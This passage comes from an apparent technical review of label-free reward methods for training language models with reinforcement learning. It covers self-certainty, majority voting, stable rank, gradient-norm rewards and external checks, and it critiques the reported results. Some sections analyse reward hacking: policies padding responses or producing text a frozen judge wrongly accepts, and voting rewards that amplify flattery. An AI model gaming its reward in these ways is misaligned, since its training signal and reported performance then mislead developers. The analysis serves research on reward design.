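Jin and colleagues also found that training on self-certainty made the model more confident in both correct and wrong programs, with a smaller gap in confidence between the two than after training on test results. The reward became less informative as the model learned to maximise it.

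Training briefly on confidence did not prevent later learning from test results. After 50 steps on self-certainty, 40 steps on test results brought accuracy to 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using test results throughout. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. Rewarding confidence might therefore reduce the number of tests developers need early in training, provided they switch to test results soon enough.

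Training on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5 itself only slowed the decline. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy there still fell from 16% to 10%.

Qwen3-4B was an exception. After training on self-certainty, it solved 41.5% of LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% after training on test results, and this lead lasted until the end of the run. On the newer problems in v6, however, it solved 26.3% after training on self-certainty and 26.5% after training on test results.

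### Discounting weak agreement

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. Its method rewards an answer only if the vote passes a strict threshold, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. In the earlier example, a 50% threshold would withhold the reward from the wrong answer, which had 40% of the votes. That threshold would not help if 90% of rollouts made the same mistake.

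*CoVerRL* (2026) has one model alternate between solving problems and verifying solutions. The verifier learns from votes among the model's answers, then filters out majority answers that are wrong. The method beat other label-free methods by 4.7% to 5.9% on mathematics, and the model's accuracy at checking its own answers rose from about 55% to over 85%. But because the verifier learns from the votes, it may still miss errors that nearly all rollouts share.

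Researchers have made similar repairs to confidence rewards. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares the certainty of different rollouts at several levels and uses the result only selectively, instead of rewarding the average. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) scores the policy's tokens by how well a second model predicts them. The policy can no longer earn reward just by becoming more certain, but it might still learn to write easily predicted text, such as repetition.

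### What a random reward can achieve

An improvement after training does not prove that the reward identified good responses. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random or wrong rewards also improved some Qwen models. *GRPO and Reward Design*, an online textbook chapter, treats this as a reason to be fundamentally sceptical of such training.

If a coin toss decides whether a rollout earns 1 or 0, correct and incorrect responses have the same expected advantage. Any reliable gain must come from something else, such as a side effect of the algorithm or a change in how the model presents its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* cites an earlier study's explanation for the early gains from intrinsic rewards, which is that models learn the correct output format. The 32 problems with wrong votes fit this explanation, since accuracy elsewhere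 rose without correct labels.

Jin and colleagues included a random reward in two of their comparisons. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5 with the random reward, 14.5% with the best of the four confidence rewards and 18.5% with a reward based on test results. On AIME 2024, it scored 27.5% with the random reward, again higher than with any of the confidence rewards. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct performed about the same with random and confidence rewards. They did not test a random reward on Qwen3-4B, the model that did so well with self-certainty, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from the reward.

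A fair test therefore needs a second run with the same model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but a random reward. Only the difference between the two runs is evidence for rewarding confidence or agreement. A third run that rewards only the correct answer format would show how much of the remaining gain comes from formatting. Researchers should repeat the comparison on several model families, because Qwen and Llama models behaved differently in the collapse experiments.

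Results also depend on when training stops. Training on token entropy looks better than training on test results if researchers report its best step, but worse if they report its last. Finding the best step requires correct answers, which the method is supposed to do without.

### From mathematics to values

Voting works well in mathematics partly because correct attempts all reach the same answer, while errors tend to produce different ones. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 7% of the votes, so the correct answer gets the most votes even though the model is usually wrong.

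This advantage shrinks when a question has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the vote is right only if the model is right more than half the time. TTRL's results on GPQA, where each question has four options, are consistent with this. Across six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison, GPQA scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 percentage points, far below most of the gains in mathematics. The number of options is probably not the only reason, because the models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge.

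Questions about values often have few options and no answer key. Suppose a model confirms a user's false belief in 60% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. If voting counts these as two answers, with β = 1 it raises the share of flattering responses to 80% after one full update and 92% after two. If the model had corrected the user 60% of the time, the same vote would have made it more honest by the same amount. The reward rises equally in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the model has become more flattering or more honest.

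When users' tastes differ, for example when some want brief answers and others want long ones, a vote rewards the kind the model already prefers and makes the other rarer. In an instruction-tuned model, that preference may come from earlier human labels, and training would then amplify it without checking those labels.

Of the results in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, those on AlpacaEval come closest to measuring helpfulness. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 3.7% to 7.1% after training on self-certainty, but it also rose to 6.9% after training on correct answers to mathematics problems. Those answers contain no information about what users find helpful. The model probably became better at following instructions in general, and a random reward might have produced part of the gain.

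## Rewards computed from hidden states and gradients

Confidence and agreement rewards use only a model's outputs, meaning its token probabilities and its answers. Several recent methods instead compute rewards from the hidden states that each layer produces for each token, or from gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more probable. Like confidence rewards, these rewards need neither a judge nor an annotator. They are worth using only if they carry information about quality that confidence lacks, and if they still carry it as training proceeds.

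### How stable rank is computed

Tang and Yang's reward, stable rank, measures how widely the hidden states of a response spread out. The final layer produces one hidden state per token, and stacking them as rows gives a matrix H. The singular values of H, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is

SR(H) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

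Singular values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give 19/16, or about 1.19, because one direction dominates. Four equal values give 4.

Stable rank is 1 divided by the main direction's share of the total, which is 16/19, or 84%, in the first example. It therefore captures less than the number of independent semantic directions that a response occupies, which is how Tang and Yang describe it. Singular values of 4, √3, 0 and 0 also give 1.19, although they cover two directions instead of four.

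An idealised case shows how stable rank depends on length. Suppose that all T hidden states are equally long vectors and that every pair has the same cosine similarity c, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Then

SR = T / (1 + (T − 1)c).

With c = 0.5, the stable rank is 1.82 for ten tokens and 1.98 for a hundred, and it never reaches 2. Extra text therefore raises the stable rank only slightly unless its hidden states differ from the earlier ones.

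Repetition lowers stable rank. Ten tokens with c = 0.1 have a stable rank of about 5.3, and adding 40 exact copies of one of their hidden states reduces it to about 1.2. This is an advantage over average log probability, which rises when a model repeats itself. In one of Tang and Yang's examples, a response about image files that got stuck repeating the word "Image" had a low stable rank.

### Why spread might indicate quality

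Two earlier findings provide the theoretical motivation. The first is that a language model computes its token probabilities from the hidden state with a single linear layer, so the number of dimensions in the hidden states limits how varied its predictions can be. Natural language seems to need many. The second is that training can squeeze a model's representations into a narrow cone, and its text then gets worse.

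Both findings concern a whole model across many contexts. Tang and Yang hypothesise that the same principle applies to single responses, but a correct answer to a narrow question may need only a few directions. Their tests give some reason for doubt. A related measure, effective rank, predicted how well whole models perform in earlier work they cite, but when they used it to score individual responses, it picked the preferred one only 54.50% of the time, barely better than guessing.

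Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to add up to one. For singular values of 4, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 3.2, because small values count for much more than in stable rank. *SLPO* (2026) measured effective rank in models that reason in hidden states instead of words. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful outcomes lowered effective rank for every combination of model, dataset and training method. This is evidence against a general rule that more spread means better reasoning, although it doesn't test stable rank.

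### Training with a frozen scorer

SR-GRPO uses stable rank as the reward in GRPO. The reward for each of the policy's responses is the stable rank of the frozen reference model's hidden states on that response. Tang and Yang give the weight β of the KL penalty as 0.01 in the main text but 0.04 in the appendix.

They freeze the scorer so that the policy cannot raise its reward by changing the geometry of its own hidden states. The same weights choose the tokens and produce the hidden states, so a score computed on the policy itself would change meaning during training. This would happen even though GRPO only adjusts the probabilities of sampled responses and would not push the weights directly towards a higher-scoring geometry.

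The frozen copy needs little memory because Tang and Yang train only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and switching these off restores the original model. Computing the reward takes one pass through the network and a short calculation.

### Stable rank against prompted judges

Tang and Yang first tested stable rank on RewardBench's pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They compared it with three ways of prompting the same model to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method chose the preferred response, averaged over five categories.

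| | Scores from 1 to 5 | Direct comparison | Yes-or-no question | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.76 | 47.12 | 65.57 | 66.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 37.15 | 53.46 | 65.85 | 75.95 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 42.44 | 62.11 | 66.27 | 70.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.37 | 56.65 | 58.14 | 68.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.70 | 71.98 | 78.02 | 84.04 |

Stable rank had the highest average for every model. It led by a substantial ten percentage points with Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 0.34 points with Qwen3-8B, which is practically a tie.

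Three of the judges that scored from 1 to 5 did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because of ties. If a judge picks each score at random, two responses get the same score 20% of the time, and the preferred one gets the higher score 40% of the time. The three judges' results of 37% to 42% are close to this 40%, which suggests they were guessing and ties counted as errors. Tang and Yang do not state how they handled ties.

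How ties are scored matters most for Qwen3-8B. If ties counted as errors and as few as 0.7% of the pairs were tied, giving ties half credit would erase stable rank's lead. Whole-number scores usually tie more often than that, while two different responses almost never have exactly the same stable rank.

The direct comparisons are also hard to interpret. Tang and Yang showed each pair in both orders and counted only the verdicts that agreed. A judge guessing at random would score 25% if they treated conflicting verdicts as errors, but 50% if they left those pairs out. The yes-or-no question avoids this ambiguity because it gives each response a continuous score, so it is the fairest baseline. Stable rank beat it by 1.4 to 10.2 points.

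Stable rank has large weaknesses that the averages don't show. On safety, stable rank with Llama-3.1-8B chose the preferred response only 43.90% of the time, compared with 74.75% for the yes-or-no question. With Qwen3-8B, all three prompted baselines except direct comparison beat stable rank on safety by about ten points or more. A refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another, and the motivation for stable rank doesn't explain how the spread of hidden states could be used to distinguish these cases.

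### Sensitivity without a judging prompt

Computing stable rank doesn't require asking the model about quality, but it still requires a template to join the prompt and the response. Tang and Yang tested three models with six templates, including one that labels the two parts "Question" and "Answer". Each model's overall accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the templates.

Accuracy in individual categories varied much more. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on mathematics ranged from 52.80% to 68.46% depending on the template, and with Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on safety ranged from 52.82% to 62.63%. So although stable rank doesn't depend on the wording of a judging instruction, it is still somewhat sensitive to the prompt. Since developers use one template throughout training, repeated sampling would not average out the template's effect.

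The choice of layer matters even more. Stable rank was no better than guessing in early and middle layers and became useful only near the end of the network. Tang and Yang report 95% to 98% accuracy on mathematics for layer 27 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 66.44% for the final layer in their main results. Either the score changes sharply between neighbouring layers or the two figures conflict.

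They also used RewardBench to justify using the final layer and to choose stable rank over related measures. The reward is computed without preference labels, but labels helped confirm its design, so its accuracy on RewardBench may be somewhat inflated.

### Shorter responses score higher

Across the 5,970 responses in RewardBench, stable rank had a rank correlation of −0.294 with the number of tokens and −0.368 with the number of sentences. Tang and Yang see this as a strength, because learned reward models often favour long answers. But stable rank could also be picking some preferred responses mainly because they are shorter.

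Effective rank, a related measure, chose the preferred solution in only 12.75% of the mathematics pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its choices would give about 87%. Effective rank tends to grow with response length, so the rejected solutions are probably longer in most of these pairs. If so, always choosing the shorter solution might match stable rank's accuracy of 84.34%. Tang and Yang do not report how such a rule performs.

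Length is a less convincing explanation for the 88.41% accuracy that stable rank reached on code with Qwen3-8B, because the correct and buggy programs in each pair are probably similar in length. When Tang and Yang cut every input to 128 tokens, accuracy on code fell to 24.80%. They attribute this to missing program logic, but that alone should only reduce accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Many pairs may have become identical because the cut came before the bug, and their tied scores may have been counted as errors.

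Tang and Yang also conclude that stable rank captures coherence and reasoning. Responses whose sentences were consistently relevant to the prompt scored higher, with a correlation of 0.316. But most of these correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The evidence on reasoning words such as "because" does come from comparing responses to the same prompt, but it is weak. The ordinary correlation was 0.139 and the rank correlation was practically zero, so a few pairs with large differences may have produced the effect.

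### How large are the gains?

Tang and Yang tested four models with Best-of-N sampling on five science and mathematics benchmarks. Their abstract reports an average improvement of 11.3 percentage points over greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable token. The detailed results imply much smaller gains in average accuracy with 16 samples, at about 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.0 for Phi-3.5-mini, 4.5 for Llama-3.2-1B and 5.6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The 11.3 figure appears to be a relative gain misreported as percentage points.

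The smaller gains still look real. Choosing by stable rank beat choosing at random for all four models, whether they drew 4, 8 or 16 samples. The size of the advantage is uncertain. Random choice should do equally well regardless of the number of samples, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's average with random choice varied between 33.6% and 36.3%. Tang and Yang also do not compare stable rank with a majority vote over the same samples, which needs no labels either.

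The training experiments used general prompts and ran for 400 steps on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 300 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The science and mathematics rows give average accuracy in per cent, while the chat rows give Elo ratings based on verdicts by GPT-4o mini.

| | Untrained | Reward model | Self-judgement, 1 to 5 | Perplexity | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 33.3 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 | 34.5 |
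| Qwen, mathematics | 28.0 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, chat | 1036.2 | 1043.3 | 1041.2 | 1040.9 | 1062.4 |
| DeepSeek, science | 35.8 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 58.5 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek, chat | 913.5 | 918.4 | 919.2 | 917.0 | 932.5 |

According to the abstract, SR-GRPO improves the Qwen model by 10% on science and 19% on mathematics. These figures match its gains over the policy trained on a reward model, which got worse in both areas. Compared with the untrained model, the gains are 1.2 and 4.4 percentage points, or about 4% and 16% in relative terms.

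Much of the mathematics gain comes from very few problems. Qwen's AIME accuracy rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, or from one correct answer out of 30 to four. That increase accounts for 2.5 of the 4.4 points gained in mathematics, and self-judgement achieved the same AIME score. The science gain comes entirely from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 19.0% to 21.2%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may simply have become better at giving a readable answer.

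DeepSeek's largest improvement was on OlympiadBench, from 43.6% to 58.5%. But every other reward in the comparison also raised that score to at least 55.0%, so most of the gain probably came from something the training runs had in common. Tang and Yang did not include a run with random rewards, which would have helped isolate the contribution of stable rank.

The chat results are more distinctive because no other reward came close on Qwen. On the usual Elo scale, a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons with the untrained model. This is a modest improvement in open-ended conversation, where there is little evidence that confidence rewards work, though a single language model judged the comparisons.

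### What the policy can still exploit

A policy cannot change a frozen scorer, but it still chooses the text that gets scored. In Simonds and colleagues' experiments, policies still found wrong answers that a frozen judge accepted. A policy rewarded for stable rank might leave out useful explanation, or add varied but irrelevant words whose hidden states point in new directions.

Tang and Yang argue that stable rank balances variety with coherence, but their published tests use ordinary responses, not text written to raise the score. They report results at the end of training but don't show how stable rank, accuracy or response length changed during it. Their runs of 300 to 400 steps may also be too short to reveal a decline, since the most stable majority-voting run collapsed much later.

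All of this evidence for stable rank comes from the paper that proposed it. A useful independent test would train for much longer, include a random reward and a reward for short responses, and have people compare the results.

### A hidden-state reward that rose while accuracy fell

A master's thesis shows how a promising internal signal can fail as a reward. Hajrullahu (2025), in *Learning from Within*, measured how much a response's average hidden state changes from one layer to the next. With h_l as the average hidden state at layer l, the reward is

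mean of ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / Z + mean of ‖h_{l+1} − 2h_l + h_{l−1}‖ / Z,

where Z is the distance between the first and last layers' averages. The first term measures the size of the steps and the second how sharply the path bends. If the hidden states were positions on a line, a steady path of 0, 1, 2, 3 would earn 0.33, while a path of 0, 2, 1, 3 would earn 1.56. The reward therefore favours large changes of direction on the way to the same endpoint.

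Hajrullahu first computed this score during ordinary training on correct answers, without using it as a reward. A randomly chosen correct response scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 62% for the 3-billion model and 78% for the 7-billion model. These figures pool responses to 512 problems, so the score may partly distinguish easy problems from hard ones, which would not help GRPO choose between answers to the same problem.

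When the score became the only reward, it rose for all three models while measured accuracy collapsed.

| | Math12k, before | Math12k, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 50% | 0% | 58% | 53% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64% | 0% | 61% | 13% |
| 7 billion parameters | 73% | 4% | 77% | 76% |

The Math12k results exaggerate the damage, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. The reward gave no incentive to do so, and the models largely stopped. The GSM8K scoring used a more flexible way of finding the answer, and there the smallest and largest models lost little. The 3-billion-parameter model's fall to 13% is harder to explain by formatting alone. Hajrullahu stopped the runs for the two smaller models after 55 and 115 of 345 planned steps.

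The score in this experiment came from the model being trained, whereas SR-GRPO uses a frozen copy. Freezing the scorer might have helped, but the thesis did not test this. The thesis does show that a score can be related to correctness before training and still be a bad objective.

*Silence the Judge* (2026) measures agreement between rollouts using their hidden states, so it doesn't have to extract and match final answers. It takes the final token's hidden state from each rollout, estimates the centre of the group while reducing the influence of outliers, and gives each rollout a continuous reward that is higher the closer it is to the centre. But if most rollouts share an error, the centre will probably lie among them, and the error will be rewarded, as it would be in majority voting.

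### Rewarding small gradients

Gradients are another internal signal. The gradient of a response's loss has one entry per model weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The gradient's norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is large when training on the response would change the weights a lot and small when the model already fits the response well.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, call their method VIGOR. For each of eight responses to a prompt, it computes the gradient g of the average negative log probability per token, without updating the model. The raw score is

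S = −√T · ‖g‖,

where T is the number of tokens.

The factor √T corrects for response length. The gradients of individual tokens point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average shrinks as a response gets longer. Wen and colleagues measured a norm of about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000 tokens. Multiplying by √T gives about 2,850 in both cases.

Without the correction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to write longer and longer responses, and its final accuracy on GSM8K was 0.08%, compared with 81.80% with the full method. The 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score fell by only 1.5 points. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models give a less noisy signal, but the smaller model also trained for more steps (156 against 66) and at twice the learning rate.

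VIGOR then replaces the raw scores with ranks, evenly spaced from −1 for the worst response to +1 for the best. This stops one extreme gradient from dominating an update. It also keeps the training signal from shrinking when all eight scores are almost equal, because the ranks always run from −1 to +1.

The researchers trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. They compared VIGOR with rewards for correct answers and with self-certainty, the confidence reward from Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

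| | Before training | Correct answers | Self-certainty | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.34 | 59.17 | 57.10 | 59.14 |
| 3 billion parameters, code | 16.98 | 22.66 | 26.79 | 27.95 |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 42.58 | 67.14 | 66.46 | 69.77 |
| 7 billion parameters, code | 9.69 | 31.45 | 38.51 | 40.42 |

VIGOR did better than self-certainty in all four rows, and for the larger model it also beat training on correct answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, most of VIGOR's lead over self-certainty in mathematics came from AMC, a set of 83 problems. In a separate test that trained the 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems, VIGOR scored lower than self-certainty on code, 23.64% against 25.43%.

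That programming run also raised the mathematics average from 48.34% to 56.57%. This transfer suggests that part of the gain came from following instructions or formatting answers better, as with other intrinsic rewards. Wen and colleagues did not report a random-reward run that could separate that part from the rest of the gain. Training on mathematics with VIGOR also lowered both models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, by about four points.

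### Another form of confidence?

VIGOR's score is closely related to confidence. In the output layer, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, the gradient norm for a single token is

‖p − e‖ · ‖h‖,

where p is the list of token probabilities, e is a list with 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for all others, and h is the hidden state. With only two possible tokens, the first factor is 0.71 if the chosen token had a probability of 0.5, and 0.14 if it had a probability of 0.9. A more confident choice therefore produces a smaller gradient. For a whole response the match is looser, because gradients from different tokens can add up or cancel depending on their hidden states.

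This output layer appears to provide nearly all the useful information. When Wen and colleagues computed the gradient for that layer alone, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.53% in mathematics, against 69.77% with the full gradient. Training time also fell from 3 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 47 minutes.

Part of VIGOR's lead over self-certainty came from ranking. Applying the same ranking to self-certainty raised its mathematics average from 66.46% to 67.96%, closing nearly half the gap. The remaining 1.8 points may come from a better signal. A closer comparison would rank responses by average log probability, which, unlike self-certainty, depends on the tokens the model wrote.

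In a 198-step run, accuracy declined late in training under self-certainty but not under VIGOR. Wen and colleagues suspect that a signal spread over many weights is harder to exploit. But VIGOR's score became less informative early in training. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the best-ranked responses were correct 17.8 percentage points more often than the worst-ranked ones at step 10, and 8.9 points more often at step 20. Wen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the model's improvement.

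Padding can also improve a response's score despite the length correction. Suppose the policy adds 400 almost perfectly predictable tokens to a 100-token response, for example by repeating a passage. The new tokens add almost nothing to the summed gradient, so the average falls to a fifth, while √T grows only about 2.2-fold. The corrected norm therefore drops by more than half, which improves the score. Policies trained with VIGOR became less verbose than those trained with self-certainty, but they repeated three-token sequences about as often, and more often than policies trained on correct answers.

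VIGOR is therefore best understood as a variant of confidence with a useful correction for length. It favours responses that the current policy already fits well, so it probably leads to sharpening too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that policies might exploit it and have not tested it on dialogue or long-form writing.

### Learning the direction from labels

Using stable rank as a reward assumes that more spread is better, and the thesis assumed the same of more movement between layers. CLUE instead learns from examples what success looks like in the hidden states, without changing the model's weights. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, take the difference between a model's hidden states at the end and at the start of its reasoning. They average these differences separately for correct and incorrect past solutions. A new solution counts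 as probably correct if its difference is closer to the average for correct ones. An earlier version, *CLUE* (2025), specifies that the method uses the hidden states of every layer and averages the distances across layers.

On AIME 2024, majority voting over 64 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 17 of 30 problems (56.7%). Using CLUE to select 16 responses before the vote raised this to 21 (70.0%). The test is small, but Liang and colleagues also report improvements on science questions and a benchmark covering several domains. Hidden states therefore seem to contain information about correctness that voting does not use.

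To find that information, CLUE needs past solutions labelled right or wrong, so Liang and colleagues limit it to tasks with a reliable test of success, such as an automatic checker or a reference answer. New solutions need no labels, so one labelled collection can serve many later problems. CLUE selects among finished responses. Using it as a training reward would be a harder test, because a policy might learn to produce hidden states that resemble those of successful reasoning without solving the problem.

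## Rewards checked against something outside the model

CLUE needed a checker or an answer key to sort past solutions into right and wrong before it could find signs of success in hidden states. Developers can also use such a check directly to reward each new response. The reward then depends on something the model doesn't control, such as the output of a program or the next word of an existing text.

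An outside check helps most when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a policy answers a question with the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. In the closed-form optimum with β = 1, three full updates on majority votes push the right answer's probability below 1%. Three updates on a correct check raise it to 69%, because the check adds information the model lacked about which answer is right.

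An external check can't help if the policy never produces a right answer, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. With eight rollouts per group, a policy that is right 10% of the time produces at least one right answer in 57% of groups. If it is right 1% of the time, the share falls to 8%.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes two sources of easy checks. The first is problems whose solutions are harder to find than to check, as in Countdown. For example, a mathematician may need weeks to find a proof that software can verify in seconds. The second is existing text, where a program can compare a model's guess about how a passage continues with the actual continuation.

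### Running programs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model invent programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model has to work out one of the three from the others:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that produces this output. Any such input counts.
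- Given a description and half of the input-output examples, it writes a program that must also work on the hidden half.

Python runs the code and checks whether the answer is right. It also screens each new exercise, rejecting programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs in two runs. The last test is meant to exclude random programs, but a program that prints the result of a coin toss would pass it half the time.

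A right answer earns 1. The reward for inventing an exercise depends on s, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves in six gets 0.25. The formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the model almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

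Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its overall average reached 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0% on mathematics without this training, which makes the mathematics gain less striking. Larger coder models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for the one with 14 billion.

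Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards, so results from another model family matter. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on curated mathematics problems.

Absolute Zero is almost literally annotation-free. People wrote the prompts, the screening rules and one trivial starting program, but no training questions or answers.

### Checking proofs

Testing a program on a few inputs can miss errors that appear on others. A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee because software called a proof assistant verifies every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs for the proof assistant Lean.

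AlphaProof loses one point for every proof step, so training favors short proofs. If a proof splits into two branches that take three and five more steps, the remaining penalty is five points, the length of the longer branch, instead of eight.

AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations may have changed the meaning of the original, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

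At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score, although it needed days of computation.

AlphaProof's reward during reinforcement learning needed no human labels. But the system first learned from about 300,000 proof steps in a library of human-written proofs, and human data also helped train the translator. People translated the benchmark problems by hand. Mistranslations matter in the benchmarks because Lean can check that a proof fits the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

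### Predicting existing text

Few requests to a language model can be stated as theorems, but text exists on almost every subject. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason about how a passage continues before making a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. If the text continues with "size", the reward is 1 for "size" and 0 for "magnitude", even if both make sense. A longer correct prediction gets the same reward as a single correct token, so the model has no incentive to predict further ahead.

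A 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason was trained on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. On the hardest tokens in similar texts, its accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Dong and colleagues argue that such a direct reward inherently minimises the risk of reward hacking, since a policy can't flatter a text or change its contents. But the experiment is a narrow test of the wider claim that any text can supply useful rewards. The training texts included worked solutions, so some of the tokens the model had to predict were human-written steps towards an answer.

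Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the all-or-nothing reward with a continuous one:

r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context),

where x is the real next token, p is the current model's probability after writing a thought, and p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated copy that writes no thought. If the thought raises the probability of the real token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the thought makes the model confident in a different token and leaves the real one with 0.001, the reward is about −4.6. A confidence reward would have favoured that second thought.

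The comparison copy is a moving average of the policy's weights, and the old average counts for 99.9% of each update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this lag partly to limit reward hacking. They expected the policy to move too far from a frozen copy, and a copy with no lag to shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average on mathematics and science from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary further training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After all three versions received the same later training, the original model averaged 39.3%, the version with ordinary further training 39.9% and the RLP version 42.5%. RLP's lead over the original model thus shrank from 5.7 points to 3.2.

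The pattern was clearer in a 12-billion-parameter model. Its science average rose from 34.5% to 57.3%, a lead of almost 23 points, but later training reduced the lead to under six points. Ordinary post-training therefore also provides much of the initial gain.

Both text rewards are annotation-free, since people wrote the texts for other purposes. But they reward a model for predicting what a text contains, even if the text is false or cruel. They may improve the model's reasoning without bringing its answers closer to what users want.

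### Showing a judge a good answer

For requests with many acceptable answers, developers can give a language-model judge a reference answer to compare responses against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences. With an ordinary prompt, the judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time. With answers from GPT-4o as references and detailed instructions for using them, agreement rose to 79.1%.

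The instructions contributed much of this gain. With a simpler prompt, judges reached 73.3% using their own references and only 74.0% using GPT-4o's. Stronger judges also gained less. Compared with a carefully written prompt without references, the full method raised accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only from 83.4% to 84.6% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Shi and colleagues then used the method for training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40. Two smaller models first learned to imitate these answers. Each then judged its own responses, with or without the references, and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. The table gives the two models' scores against GPT-4's answers, as judged by language models.

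| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.0% | 27.1% | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| After imitation | 53.9% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| Then self-judgement without references | 67.5% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Then self-judgement with references | 73.1% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
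| Then a reward model instead | 73.9% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

References added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard across the two models, compared with self-judgement without references. Llama gained 5.6 and 4.9 points, respectively. Qwen's gain of 2.3 points on Arena-Hard is about as large as the margin of error.

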